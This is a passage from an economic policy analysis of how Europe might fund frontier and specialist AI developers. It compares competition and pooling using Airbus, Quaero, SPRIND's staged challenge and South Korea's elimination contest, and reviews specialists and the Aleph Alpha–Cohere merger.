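Companies may also work harder when they have rivals. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested this in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), using data from 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted the patents of 311 listed companies, giving more weight to those that other patents cited, and treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Patenting was highest at medium levels of competition and lower at both extremes.

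Innovation peaked near the middle of the range of competition, where profits averaged about 5% of sales. Innovation can also affect competition, so Aghion and colleagues repeated the test using changes in competition caused by privatisations, the EU's single market and the decisions of Britain's competition authority. These changes had little obvious link to innovation, and the test produced a curve of the same shape.

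Their explanation is that competition can encourage evenly matched companies to innovate but discourage those that are far behind. When two companies have equally good technology, fierce competition leaves both with low profits, and each can earn more by inventing something better. A company that is far behind has less to gain, because even if it catches up, it joins a market where nobody earns much.

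On this theory, competition should spur OpenAI and Anthropic, which are close together, and could discourage Mistral, which is far behind both. But Mistral might spend more on research if it faced a second European developer of about its own quality.

Applying the British curve directly to AI is risky. OpenAI's loss in 2025 was well outside the range of the data, and it reflects investment at least as much as competition. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in an industry that relies on secrecy and open publication.

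Mistral already has plenty of competition from American and Chinese models, so a European rival would add little as long as customers are free to buy those models. If European governments reserve contracts for European suppliers, as Mistral's head of public affairs has proposed, foreign developers could not compete with Mistral for those contracts, and a second European bidder would matter a great deal.

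European customers have also benefited from lower prices without a European price war. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text with GPT-4 by 92%. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought that leading developers barely covered their variable costs. Such low prices leave developers little to spend on the next generation of models, so price competition makes them more dependent on investors.

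### American and Chinese developers

The United States has several frontier developers, and changes in their ranking are a good argument against a government funding only the early leader. In September 2023 OpenAI had a clear lead. In November 2024 Anthropic was fourth on the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used, although users preferred the top model to Anthropic's only 58% of the time. By 2026 Anthropic had the highest-ranked model and more quarterly revenue than OpenAI.

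The American case is weak evidence about what happens when a government splits €12 billion three ways, because the American developers did not divide a fixed budget. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their money mostly from investors who saw a chance of very large profits, and Google pays for its models out of its other businesses. Competition in America probably increased the total invested.

Competition in America has also pushed some developers out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the rising cost of frontier models played an important role in these deals. More recently, xAI has rented out computing power to Anthropic. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, sees this as a sign that being second-best is not a good business.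 Korinek and Vipra used xAI to show how open the market was, but it now looks more like evidence for Sutton's argument.

China is a closer comparison for Europe because its developers have less money. Even so, models from several of them outscored Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. In 2025 Z.ai and MiniMax were each spending at a rate of less than $1 billion a year. Both have probably spent more since, but European investors could match these amounts for more than one company.

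Open publication helps the Chinese developers avoid each paying for the same research. DeepSeek described V3's design in detail in December 2024. Seven months later Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a very similar design. Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, includes a method that DeepSeek had published for processing long texts with less computation. American developers also used to share their findings, but the leading ones largely stopped after ChatGPT's success in 2022.

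This looks like the outcome Senyuta and Zigic predict, in which many developers survive because each can use the others' research. Sharing research reduces one of the main disadvantages of having several developers. But everyone who reads the papers benefits, including Mistral, so Europe can gain from Chinese openness without a large group of its own developers.

Some Chinese developers are also less separate than they appear. Alibaba and Tencent both invested in Moonshot and Baichuan, and Alibaba also trains its own models. IPS Journal describes the industry as dominated by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, much as large technology companies dominate in America. Chinese developers have a big home market where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models, but several still dropped out. Korinek and Vipra listed 01.AI among the close challengers in late 2024, and it gave up training very large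 models a few months later.

### Airbus and Quaero

Supporters of a single European developer often point to Airbus. France and West Germany founded it in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers that none of Europe's national manufacturers could match alone. Spain joined soon afterwards and Britain in 1979. Governments lent it money to develop new aircraft and took repayment from sales, so they bore much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of these loans were illegal subsidies.

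Airbus had few orders in its first years and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003. Its history shows that a pooled European company can catch up in an industry with huge fixed costs if its owners keep funding it for decades. Airbus also had to sell to airlines that could have bought from Boeing, so it could not survive on political support alone.

Airbus differs from an AI developer mainly in how long its products last. The A320 entered service in 1988, and Airbus still sells updated versions, so it has spread the original development cost over more than 12,000 aircraft. An AI model lasts about a year. Patient funding would not have been enough to save Airbus if it had needed to replace the A320 every year at 2.4 times the previous cost.

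Airbus also shows that political compromises can cause delays. It divides production among its member countries, and in 2006 the A380's wiring didn't fit, partly because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used different versions of the same design software. Deliveries slipped by about two years. Similar compromises are likely in AI. IPS Journal suggests backing the German chip maker Infineon as a second champion, partly as a counterweight to France's Mistral.

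Leicht proposes an "Airbus model" for frontier AI, in which governments take the early risk and own the resulting company. Europe, Canada and Australia would fund one new developer and buy roughly half of the existing sector for about $25 billion to get its staff and technology. Unlike IPS Journal, he would not build on Mistral, because he thinks top researchers no longer believe in companies that have failed to reach the frontier.

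He puts the total cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for about 3 million chips and the data centres to house them. He admits that his chip estimates could be well off and that some readers will take the plan as proof that it can't be done. He wants to put everything into one developer, but he thinks it would need hundreds of billions of dollars, so merging Europe's present developers would not be enough.

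Critics of European champions often cite Quaero. French president Jacques Chirac and German chancellor Gerhard Schröder announced the project in 2005, and the press quickly called it a European answer to Google. The partners disagreed about what to build, and Germany left to start its own programme, Theseus. In 2008 the European Commission approved €99 million of French state aid for the remaining project. Quaero produced research on searching images, sound and video, but no search engine that competed with Google.

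Google spent $2.8 billion on research and development in 2008. Quaero's public funding, meant to last five years, equalled about two or three weeks of that spending. More than 20 companies and research institutes also shared the money, so Quaero did not really test concentrating funding in one developer. Its failure is better evidence against announcing a champion and then giving it a research grant. In that respect, it more closely resembles some of the EU's smaller AI programmes than a company like Mistral.

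Airbus and Quaero are only two cases, and people remember them because one was a clear success and the other a clear failure. They can help identify what to look for, but they can't be used to estimate an AI developer's chance of success.

### Sharing compute and dropping the weakest

A funder could avoid committing permanently to either one developer or several by paying for one large computing centre that rival teams can use. The teams would compete on methods while sharing the cost of chips, data and the engineers who keep the machines running.

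Teams could also take turns using the same chips. Suppose a centre has 12,000 chips like those that trained Mistral Large 4. Three teams could each use 4,000 all year, or each could use all 12,000 for a third of the year. On all 12,000, a run the size of Large 4's would take about 20 days instead of two months, if it ran equally efficiently on more chips. Sharing doesn't increase the total computing time, so one team could do more training only if another did less. A shared centre is also a single point of failure, and somebody has to decide which team goes first.

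Staged funding solves more of the problem. The funder supports several teams while the work is cheap, drops the weakest, and gives the survivors more. Suppose a government with €12 billion gives three teams €0.5 billion each to build smaller models, then gives the remaining €10.5 billion to the best one. The winner receives €11 billion, 8% less than if the government had funded it alone. By the earlier formula, this delays the winner by four or five weeks, compared with ten to fifteen months if the government had split all the money three ways.

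The winner may lose more time than that if it has to wait for a jury before it can order chips. Staging also works only if early results predict later ones. They may, because small training runs can forecast how a larger model of the same design will perform. Such runs are less useful for predicting whether a company can manage thousands of chips, hire well or find customers.

Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is trying this method with its €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge. SPRIND (2026) announced ten teams in July, including two each from Britain and Switzerland.

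| Stage | Teams | Maximum per team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, until February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | Up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3, until autumn 2028 | Up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

Each of the three winners would receive €26.5 million in total, together almost two-thirds of the money. SPRIND takes no shares in return. A jury of researchers and founders decides who stays in the competition.

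€26.5 million would barely pay for one final training run like Large 4's, so the teams can't compete by building a larger version of an existing model. SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) excludes small improvements to existing designs, and teams had to propose at least a tenfold gain in something important, such as data or energy efficiency. The programme comes close to meeting Nelson's conditions of large possible advances, much uncertainty and cheap early trials.

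Raising capital after the competition will be the difficult part. SPRIND wants to create at least three European frontier developers and promises to help each winner raise €1 billion in autumn 2028, but it has not committed to providing that money itself. If frontier costs grow at the published rates for two more years, €1 billion will then buy about as much as €80 million to €170 million does today. Three winners would also have to split the available capital again, just when each attempt becomes expensive.

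### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has gone further than any European country in testing staged funding for large general-purpose models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Korea Times (2025) reports that they would share about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff. The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two were left, and aimed to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

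By August 2026 Naver Cloud and NC AI were out of the competition, and Motif Technologies had joined through a playoff. The second evaluation then eliminated Motif, even though it had by far the best score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Han and Kim (2026) obtained the detailed results and showed in *Second Round of Dokpamo* how this happened.

| Team | Index score | Points it earned in the contest (maximum 25) | Result |
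|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 11.75 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.25 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.75 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.75 | Advanced |

The index counted for only a quarter of the marks, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to four points. Experts and users awarded 60 of the 100 marks. Users gave Motif 14.1 points, below the four-team average of 17.6, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). These users were 49 professionals and fewer than 200 members of the public.

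The ministry may have been right to consider usability, since the contest was meant to spread AI through industry as well as to build a strong model. But a jury looking for the developer most likely to reach the frontier should give less weight to a small group's opinions of an early product. It is as easy to choose the wrong team through staged funding as through a single early decision.

Mistral's 38 in October was reportedly the highest score outside the United States and China. That is hard to reconcile with Motif's 47, so the two scores may come from different versions of the index. In the Korean comparison, the leading American models scored 61 to 63, so even Motif's score was only about three-quarters of theirs.

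The ministry had already begun to doubt that competition among small teams could close the gap. In October it announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public equity, more than 23 times the contest's original budget. According to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), the government may set up one company with several leading developers, and participants would have to match the public investment. About 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $290,000 per chip. That is several times the likely cost at Mistral's site, so it presumably covers more than the chips.

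Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said the government had to choose between giving competing companies more chips and pooling everything. The companies in the contest told him that reaching the frontier would require pooling. They know the work best, but they also stand to receive the money. Ryu admitted that the contest had created a "stigma" for the companies it eliminated. A European contest would have the same problem, because private investors might not fund a developer that a public jury had just rejected.

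He still defends the contest. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports his argument that a year earlier few Korean companies were trying to build their own models, and that the contest helped one reach third place in a global ranking. But many in the industry call the elimination rounds a failure. Both views can be correct, since the contest produced several capable teams for little money but left them all far from the frontier.

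The contest will continue alongside the new project. The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports that two finalists are due to be chosen in February 2027 and that the frontier project is due to start in March. Each finalist should get 1,000 chips for 2027 and can join the frontier project or build models for particular industries. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns that the two programmes could pay twice for the same data.

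This policy change is close to what Nelson's theory recommends, which is to use several teams while attempts are cheap and one large effort when they become expensive. It doesn't yet show that pooling works. President Lee Jae Myung included the 4.7 trillion won in the budget he presented to parliament on 2 November, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026), and the ministry has not chosen the companies. Even if the project succeeds, it will be hard to tell how much of the success came from combining the teams and how much from spending more than 20 times as much.

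## Developers that specialise in one domain

European developers would duplicate much less of each other's research if one worked on speech, another on driving and a third on drug design. Private investors have already backed many such specialists, and six cases give an idea of what this approach costs and how well it works.

### What investors have put in

| Developer | Domain | Equity raised | Latest valuation | Owners and investors |
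|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs (UK) | Drug design | At least $7.7 billion | Undisclosed, reportedly about $50 billion (November 2026) | Subsidiary of Alphabet (US) |
| Wayve (UK) | Driving | $2.8 billion, part of it conditional | $8.6 billion (February 2026) | Largely foreign-financed |
| Helsing (Germany) | Defence | €600 million and $1.8 billion in its last two rounds | $18 billion (July 2026) | Mainly European-owned, by its own account |
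| ElevenLabs (UK) | Speech | $781 million | $22 billion (September 2026) | Largely American-financed |
| Black Forest Labs (Germany) | Images and video | At least $331 million | $3.25 billion (December 2025) | Largely American-financed |
| DeepL (Germany) | Translation | $300 million in its last known round | $2 billion (2024) | European and North American investors |

Isomorphic has raised far more than the other five developers. BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C* gives the total, and NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round* repeats the valuation from a Bloomberg report. Isomorphic is also the only one that belongs to a foreign company, Google's parent Alphabet, though it works from London and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund has invested in it.

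The amounts in the table for the other five add up to about $6.7 billion. With earlier rounds at Helsing and DeepL, the total is probably close to the $7.5 billion, including loans, that Mistral has raised. Some of Wayve's money is conditional. Balderton Capital's *Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform* separates $1.2 billion of equity from about $300 million that Uber will invest only if Wayve reaches agreed milestones. The $2.8 billion total in City AM's *Wayve raises $1.2bn as self-driving firm gears up for robotaxi launch* probably includes both. An American, a British and a Japanese investor led the round.

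Helsing's latest investors are mostly North American. *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and a Canadian pension fund. Helsing nevertheless told Defense News that it remains predominantly European-owned (*Helsing raises $1.8 billion in Europe’s biggest defense-startup round*, 2026). Both can be true, because $1.8 billion buys only about 10% of a company worth $18 billion.

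ElevenLabs has the most revenue relative to the money it has raised. It had raised $781 million by February 2026, according to CIOL's *ElevenLabs Raises $500M Series D at $11B Valuation, Triples Value in Year*. By November its annual recurring revenue was $700 million, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*. Mistral, which has raised nearly ten times as much, including loans, hopes to pass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. ElevenLabs' $22 billion valuation comes from a sale in which investors bought $300 million of shares from employees (ElevenLabs, 2026), so the company received no money from it to train models.

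DeepL made no profit in recent years even though its revenue grew, according to Deutschlandfunk's *DeepL kündigt weitreichenden Stellenabbau an* (2026). In May 2026 it announced it would cut 250 of its more than 1,000 jobs. Techzine's *DeepL is laying off a quarter of its workforce* reports that DeepL had considered a stock-market listing at $5 billion the year before, and that nobody outside the company knows whether it still plans to list.

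The amount a specialist raises is a poor guide to what its models cost. Helsing also builds strike drones and an 11-metre autonomous jet, and Isomorphic needs money for laboratory work and clinical trials.

### What they train and how well it works

ElevenLabs trains models that speak, transcribe and translate in more than 90 languages. By its own account, its two newest text-to-speech models led Artificial Analysis's ranking in September 2026. The ranking is based on listeners' choices between two recordings, made without knowing which model produced each. This puts ElevenLabs ahead of much richer companies that also sell speech models, including Google and OpenAI.

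Isomorphic's drug design engine, IsoDDE, predicts how molecules fit together and how strongly they bind. *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* (Buntz, 2026) compares it with AlphaFold 3, an earlier model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic. On a set of antibody problems, IsoDDE was right about 76% of the time, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3. Open models from universities and start-ups now roughly match AlphaFold 3, which would put Isomorphic a generation ahead of them. But the results come from Isomorphic, and outsiders have not replicated them (The Pharma Letter, *Isomorphic Labs*). The company has not yet tested a drug on people. In January its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected trials to begin by the end of 2026, but in November he declined to repeat the date.

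The best test of driving software is whether the car still needs a driver. Wayve's cars began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026, with drivers on board (Lewis 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). Alphabet's Waymo already runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, and it raised $16 billion in one round in February, nearly six times what Wayve has raised in total. Wayve trains a single model on driving data from more than 70 countries, without the detailed maps that Waymo uses. Wayve says its software has driven in more than 500 cities without special training for any of them. Carmakers seem to believe in the approach. Nissan plans to sell cars with the software from its 2027 financial year, and Mercedes-Benz signed a production deal in September (Lambert 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*).

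Helsing's software combines data from drones, radar, satellites and cameras into one picture of a battlefield. Armies keep performance figures secret, so orders are the best public evidence of how well such systems work. The German government has signed a framework agreement with Helsing and its competitor Stark for strike drones and other systems, worth up to €4.3 billion, according to Money.it's *Helsing conquista il primato*. Helsing has also supplied drones to Ukraine.

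Black Forest Labs became known for image models that companies such as Adobe and Meta use. Its newest model, FLUX 3, learns from images, video and sound together, and the company can extend the same design to predict a robot's actions (Black Forest Labs, 2026). While the model was still in development and customers were testing it, the company claimed that the video version was ahead of competitors. DeepL is moving from translating text to translating speech, and it released its fastest speech-translation model in November (DeepL, 2026).

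Few of the six publish their training compute, but the known figures are small. The founders of Black Forest Labs previously created Stable Diffusion, an image generator. CzechCrunch's *Ukryli se v temném lese a vybudovali AI startup s miliardovou cenovkou* describes their method, in which the model makes a rough plan of the picture before filling in the detail. Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion in 2022, put the model's training run at about 150,000 chip-hours, or $600,000. Mistral Large 4's final run took nearly 40 times as many chip-hours, on faster chips. DeepL's main cluster in 2023 had 544 Nvidia H100s, about 4% as many chips as Mistral now has near Paris. Pataki's *Three openings for Europe in the global AI ecosystem* puts the cost of training AlphaFold 3 at about $1 million.

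These costs cover only the final training runs, and experiments probably multiply them several times over, as they do for language models. A public grant that would be a negligible part of a frontier developer's budget could still pay for several models of this kind. Time on EuroHPC's supercomputers is also worth much more to a specialised developer than to a frontier one. EUROPA's estimated 8.8 million chip-hours would cover the original Stable Diffusion run almost 60 times.

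### Laboratories betting on a different method

AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London also avoid competing with large language models, but they do not specialise in a single domain. Both want to build generally capable AI and think most of the industry is using the wrong method.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to train "world models", which predict how a physical situation will develop. The model works with a compressed description of a video that leaves out unpredictable detail, rather than predicting every pixel. A self-driving car's model, for example, has to predict where a bouncing ball is heading but not what its surface looks like. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026), or about $4.5 billion after it. Jeff Bezos's investment firm was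 among the lead investors, and several rich French families and the state bank Bpifrance also took part.

In December 2025, LeCun and engineers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that interprets images. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it did about as well as the best 2-billion-parameter models with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. Researchers close to LeCun published more work in May that supported the theory but found that current models are still brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

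Ineffable Intelligence relies on reinforcement learning. Its founder, David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's Go-playing systems, wants AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds instead of from human writing. The company raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation, mainly from American investors, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. Google, one of those investors, also rents Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to Ineffable through Google Cloud, as Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

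Learning by trial and error can use a great deal of compute because the system has to generate its own experience. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used 5,000 chips to play games against itself and only a few dozen to learn from them. Those games had exact rules and a clear winner, which most real work lacks. Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton nevertheless predict that experience will become the main source of improvement, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Their prediction depends largely on whether anyone can build simulations of business, medicine or science that are realistic enough for a system to practise in.

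Revenue is the wrong measure for these laboratories. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that a company starting with fundamental research can't have a product in three months and sales in six. AMI has enough funding to take longer. If it spread its $1.03 billion over four years and spent $50 million a year on staff, it could use the rest to rent about 100 million chip-hours a year at $2 each. That is as much as seven governments are considering giving the European Future AI Initiative.

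A funder has good reason to want laboratories such as AMI and Ineffable, even if each will probably fail. If language models stopped improving, all the companies developing them would be held back, but these laboratories could continue their work.

### What protects a specialist

A specialist needs an advantage that a general-purpose developer with a hundred times its budget can't easily buy. This is usually data, but a fixed dataset gives only temporary protection, because a richer company can license a similar one. The advantage lasts longer if customers keep supplying new data. For example, a carmaker that uses Wayve's software can send back recordings of situations the software handled badly, which Wayve can use to improve the next version.

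Specialised developers also face less competition from general models when they work with unusual data. General models learn mainly from text, images, sound and video, which are abundant on the internet. The internet has few battlefield radar recordings or measurements of how strongly a new molecule binds to a protein. Helsing and Isomorphic are therefore safer in this respect than Black Forest Labs, which trains on images and video, as Google and OpenAI also do.

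In some domains, a large model on a distant server responds too slowly. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second, so it can't wait for an answer over a mobile network. Wayve's system runs entirely on the car's computer, which limits the size of the model and gives an advantage to developers that can make a small one drive well. Delay is less dangerous in conversation, but the time limit is almost as tight. People usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns, and a caller notices when a machine takes much longer.

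Safety certification protects a supplier because approval takes time and applies to a particular version. A carmaker that has spent two years testing one system won't replace it just because a better general model has been released. In drug design, regulators approve the medicine, not the software that designed it, so certification and patents would protect Isomorphic's drugs but not its models.

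Translation has little of this protection, because general models learn many languages from their training text and both the input and output are text. A company that already pays for ChatGPT or Claude gets translation at no extra charge. DeepL's speech products are a sensible response, since live interpretation needs speed as well as accuracy, but they also put DeepL in competition with ElevenLabs and Google, which are already in that market.

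Specialists' costs rise when they expand into new areas. The final training run of MiniMax's Hailuo 02 video model probably cost at least $5 million, compared with $600,000 for the first Stable Diffusion image model. Black Forest Labs has expanded from images into video, sound and robotics. It may have had to, because a company that sells only image generation competes with chatbots that include it for free. But each addition makes the company look less like a specialist.

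BloombergGPT was an early warning that a general model could outperform a specialised one. Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced the 50-billion-parameter model in 2023, after training it on 363 billion tokens of financial text and a similar amount of general text. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) compared it with GPT-4 on questions about company reports. GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. Bloomberg had better financial data, but the questions also required reasoning and arithmetic, which GPT-4 had learned from its broader training data.

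### Specialised and general models in the same tests

More recent tests have had mixed results, and in translation the result depended on whether software or people did the scoring. The 2025 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation compared 60 systems in about 30 language pairs. Automatic scoring software put a specialised translation system from Tencent first in all but one of the pairs it entered. Professional annotators then marked errors in about half of the language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, finished in the top group in most of those pairs. The organisers trust the annotators more, partly because developers can tune their systems to score well with the software. The annotators' results are unfavourable for DeepL, which sells translation to people.

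OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised version of one of the company's models with a later general one. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave its o1 model extra training in programming and wrote procedures for choosing among thousands of candidate solutions. This version scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the human field. The general model o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with the same limit on submissions, enough for a gold medal, without the hand-written procedures. Because o3 was also a newer model, the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, but it is realistic, since customers compare a specialist developer's current model with the latest general model.

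A specialised model outperformed a general-purpose one in a test of reading documents. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built olmOCR, a model with 7 billion parameters that turns PDF pages into clean text. Poznanski and colleagues (*olmOCR*, 2025) ran about 7,000 pass-or-fail checks on some 1,400 documents, such as whether a table cell ended up next to the right neighbour. olmOCR passed 75.5% of them, compared with 69.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Converting a million pages cost about $176 with olmOCR and would have cost more than $6,000 with GPT-4o.

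The Allen Institute designed both the test and the winning model, and OpenAI has released much better models since, so the lead of less than six points may mean little today. The difference in cost is much more convincing. An archive with a billion pages would pay $176,000 instead of $6 million, and it might accept slightly worse results to save that much.

Specialisation therefore seems to work best when a company repeats one narrow task very many times. It works less well when the task needs broad knowledge or several steps of reasoning, because each new general model is likely to improve at both. Isomorphic's antibody results don't show whether specialisation is an advantage, because AlphaFold 3 is a specialised model too.

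### The claim that 90% of tasks don't need a frontier model

In TechRadar's *How Europe can compete with the US and China on AI*, two executives of the consultancy Accenture make the commercial case for specialist developers. Accenture analysed more than 9,000 tasks and found that roughly 90% did not require a frontier model. It also found that a third of organisations use up their AI budget before the year ends. The executives recommend keeping the most powerful models for work that needs them and using smaller, specialised ones for the rest.

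Accenture sells this kind of work, and the two executives don't explain how the company chose the tasks or decided which model was good enough. The figure is still plausible, because offices produce many short emails and summaries that a cheap model can handle.

But jobs usually involve several tasks. If a job has ten tasks, and each has a 90% chance of being easy enough for a small model, the chance that all ten are easy enough is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, assuming the tasks are independent. About two-thirds of such jobs would need a frontier model at least once. Hard tasks probably cluster in the same jobs, which would make the true share lower, but still well above one in ten.

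The saving may also be smaller than 90% suggests. If every task uses the same number of tokens and the small model costs a tenth as much per token, moving 90% of tasks to it cuts the bill by 81%. If each hard task uses ten times as many tokens as an easy one, the saving is only 43%, because hard tasks already made up most of the bill. The company also has to identify which tasks are hard before assigning them to a model.

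The biggest gap in the argument is that tasks that don't need a frontier model don't necessarily need a European specialist model either. A cheap general model could do most of them, and several of the best cheap models are Chinese and free to download. Accenture's figure supports buying smaller models, but it is much weaker evidence that Europe should train a separate one for each industry.

The European Patent Office is the executives' best example. It processes 400,000 pages a day with a purpose-built model of one billion parameters and an error rate below 1%. A model this small needs little compute. It uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so if a page comes to 2,000 tokens, a day's work takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A single H100 running at a tenth of its top speed could finish that in under five hours.

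The error rate is harder to interpret because the executives don't say whether it counts pages or characters. If it counts pages, up to 4,000 pages a day contain a mistake. If it counts characters, a page of 2,500 characters could have 25 mistakes and still meet the target, which would be bad in a chemical formula. The executives also don't compare the model with any alternative. The example does show that a public body can use a tiny model for a huge, repetitive task. Patent documents suit this approach because the Office has millions of them and their format changes slowly, but few employers have one task this large.

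### What specialists still buy from abroad

ElevenLabs sells voice agents that work in three steps. A speech model transcribes the caller's words, a language model works out the answer, and another speech model reads it aloud. ElevenLabs trains the speech models itself. It pays competing AI companies for the language models, as Dina (2026) reports in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*. A customer whose agent used Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would still have had working speech models, but the agent would have been unable to answer callers until somebody connected another language model.

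Some specialists are less exposed to a cut-off. Wayve's cars and Helsing's drones have to work without a connection to an outside server, so a cut-off would not stop the ones already in use. It could still slow down the engineers who write the next version, if they rely on American coding assistants as much as other programmers do. Isomorphic, an Alphabet subsidiary, is unlikely to lose access to Google's models, but Europe has no control over what the company does with its own models.

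Specialised models often begin as general ones. The Allen Institute built olmOCR by further training Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 260,000 pages that GPT-4o had transcribed. olmOCR outperformed GPT-4o, but its development depended on both general models. A European specialist that starts from an open-weight model likewise depends on other developers to release better ones.

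Adding more specialists does not remove the dependence on American general models if they all buy from the same few suppliers. Twenty developers that use these models for reasoning and code could all lose access at once. There would also be gaps in domains where nobody had trained a specialist model. A government can plan for uses such as translation, medical transcription and driving, but ministries and laboratories will also have questions next year that nobody foresaw, and general models are meant to handle those.

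Strong specialists are still valuable to Europe because they earn money, keep researchers there and develop some technology that others want to buy. A second-rate general model would cover much of what is missing if specialists could switch to it in an emergency. ElevenLabs' agents would probably be less capable for a few weeks, but they would keep working. European funders could require such a fallback as a condition of support and test it once a year, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

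## New entrants, mergers and foreign ownership

A European general-purpose model can serve as a fallback only while somebody in Europe keeps training new versions of it. Few companies have done this for long. American companies bought DeepMind and Silo AI. Aleph Alpha stopped developing large general models and is merging with a Canadian developer. The French cloud company OVHcloud wants to begin training its own models.

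### How Aleph Alpha fell behind

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. It trained the Luminous language models and sold them to German companies and public bodies that wanted an alternative to OpenAI. The company raised €23 million in 2021. A package of more than $500 million followed in 2023 and made it look like Mistral's equal.

Most of Aleph Alpha's 2023 package wasn't equity. The company has raised about $126 million of venture funding in total, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, so equity was at most a quarter of the package, and probably closer to a fifth excluding the 2021 money. Mistral raised €490 million of equity in 2023 alone.

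Research grants and promised orders made up the rest. A company is paid for an order only when it delivers, and much of that money covers the cost of the work. Aleph Alpha also had almost no sales, with revenue of less than €1 million in 2023, the latest year in its public accounts, according to Reuters' Marchandon.

In September 2024 Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was no longer enough to build a business on. Aleph Alpha turned to software and services that help customers use AI, whoever trained the model. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025 and left the company in 2026. Aleph Alpha still trains smaller models, including Kolibri, which it designed to reason in German, according to cash.ch's *Aleph Alpha*.

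### The merger with Cohere

Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells language models to companies and governments, announced in April 2026 that it planned to combine with Aleph Alpha. The combined company was reportedly valued at about $20 billion, nearly three times Cohere's valuation in September 2025. Schwarz Group, already a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised €500 million. Cohere and Aleph Alpha's *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) calls this money "structured financing", a term that can cover loans and convertible securities as well as shares. The terms are not public, so it is unclear how much of the sum is equity.

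Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement to combine on 16 September. The combined business will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. About 200 of its more than 1,000 employees will come from Aleph Alpha. The German news agency dpa describes the deal as effectively a takeover in *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026).

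The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha was only a plan in April, although some accounts treat it as complete since then. In September the companies expected to close the deal later in the year, once regulators had approved it (Cohere and Aleph Alpha, 2026). It was "in the final stages" at the end of October, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. Neither company had announced completion by early December.

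Cohere is raising money for the combined company. On 29 October, it announced the first part of a round, with Schwarz as lead investor and a target of C$7 billion (about €4.7 billion) at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (Cohere, 2026). If Cohere reaches the target, it will have sold about 20% of the company and raised more in one round than Mistral did in September. Cohere has not published how much it has received so far, according to *Cohere* (2026) on the German site digital-magazin.de.

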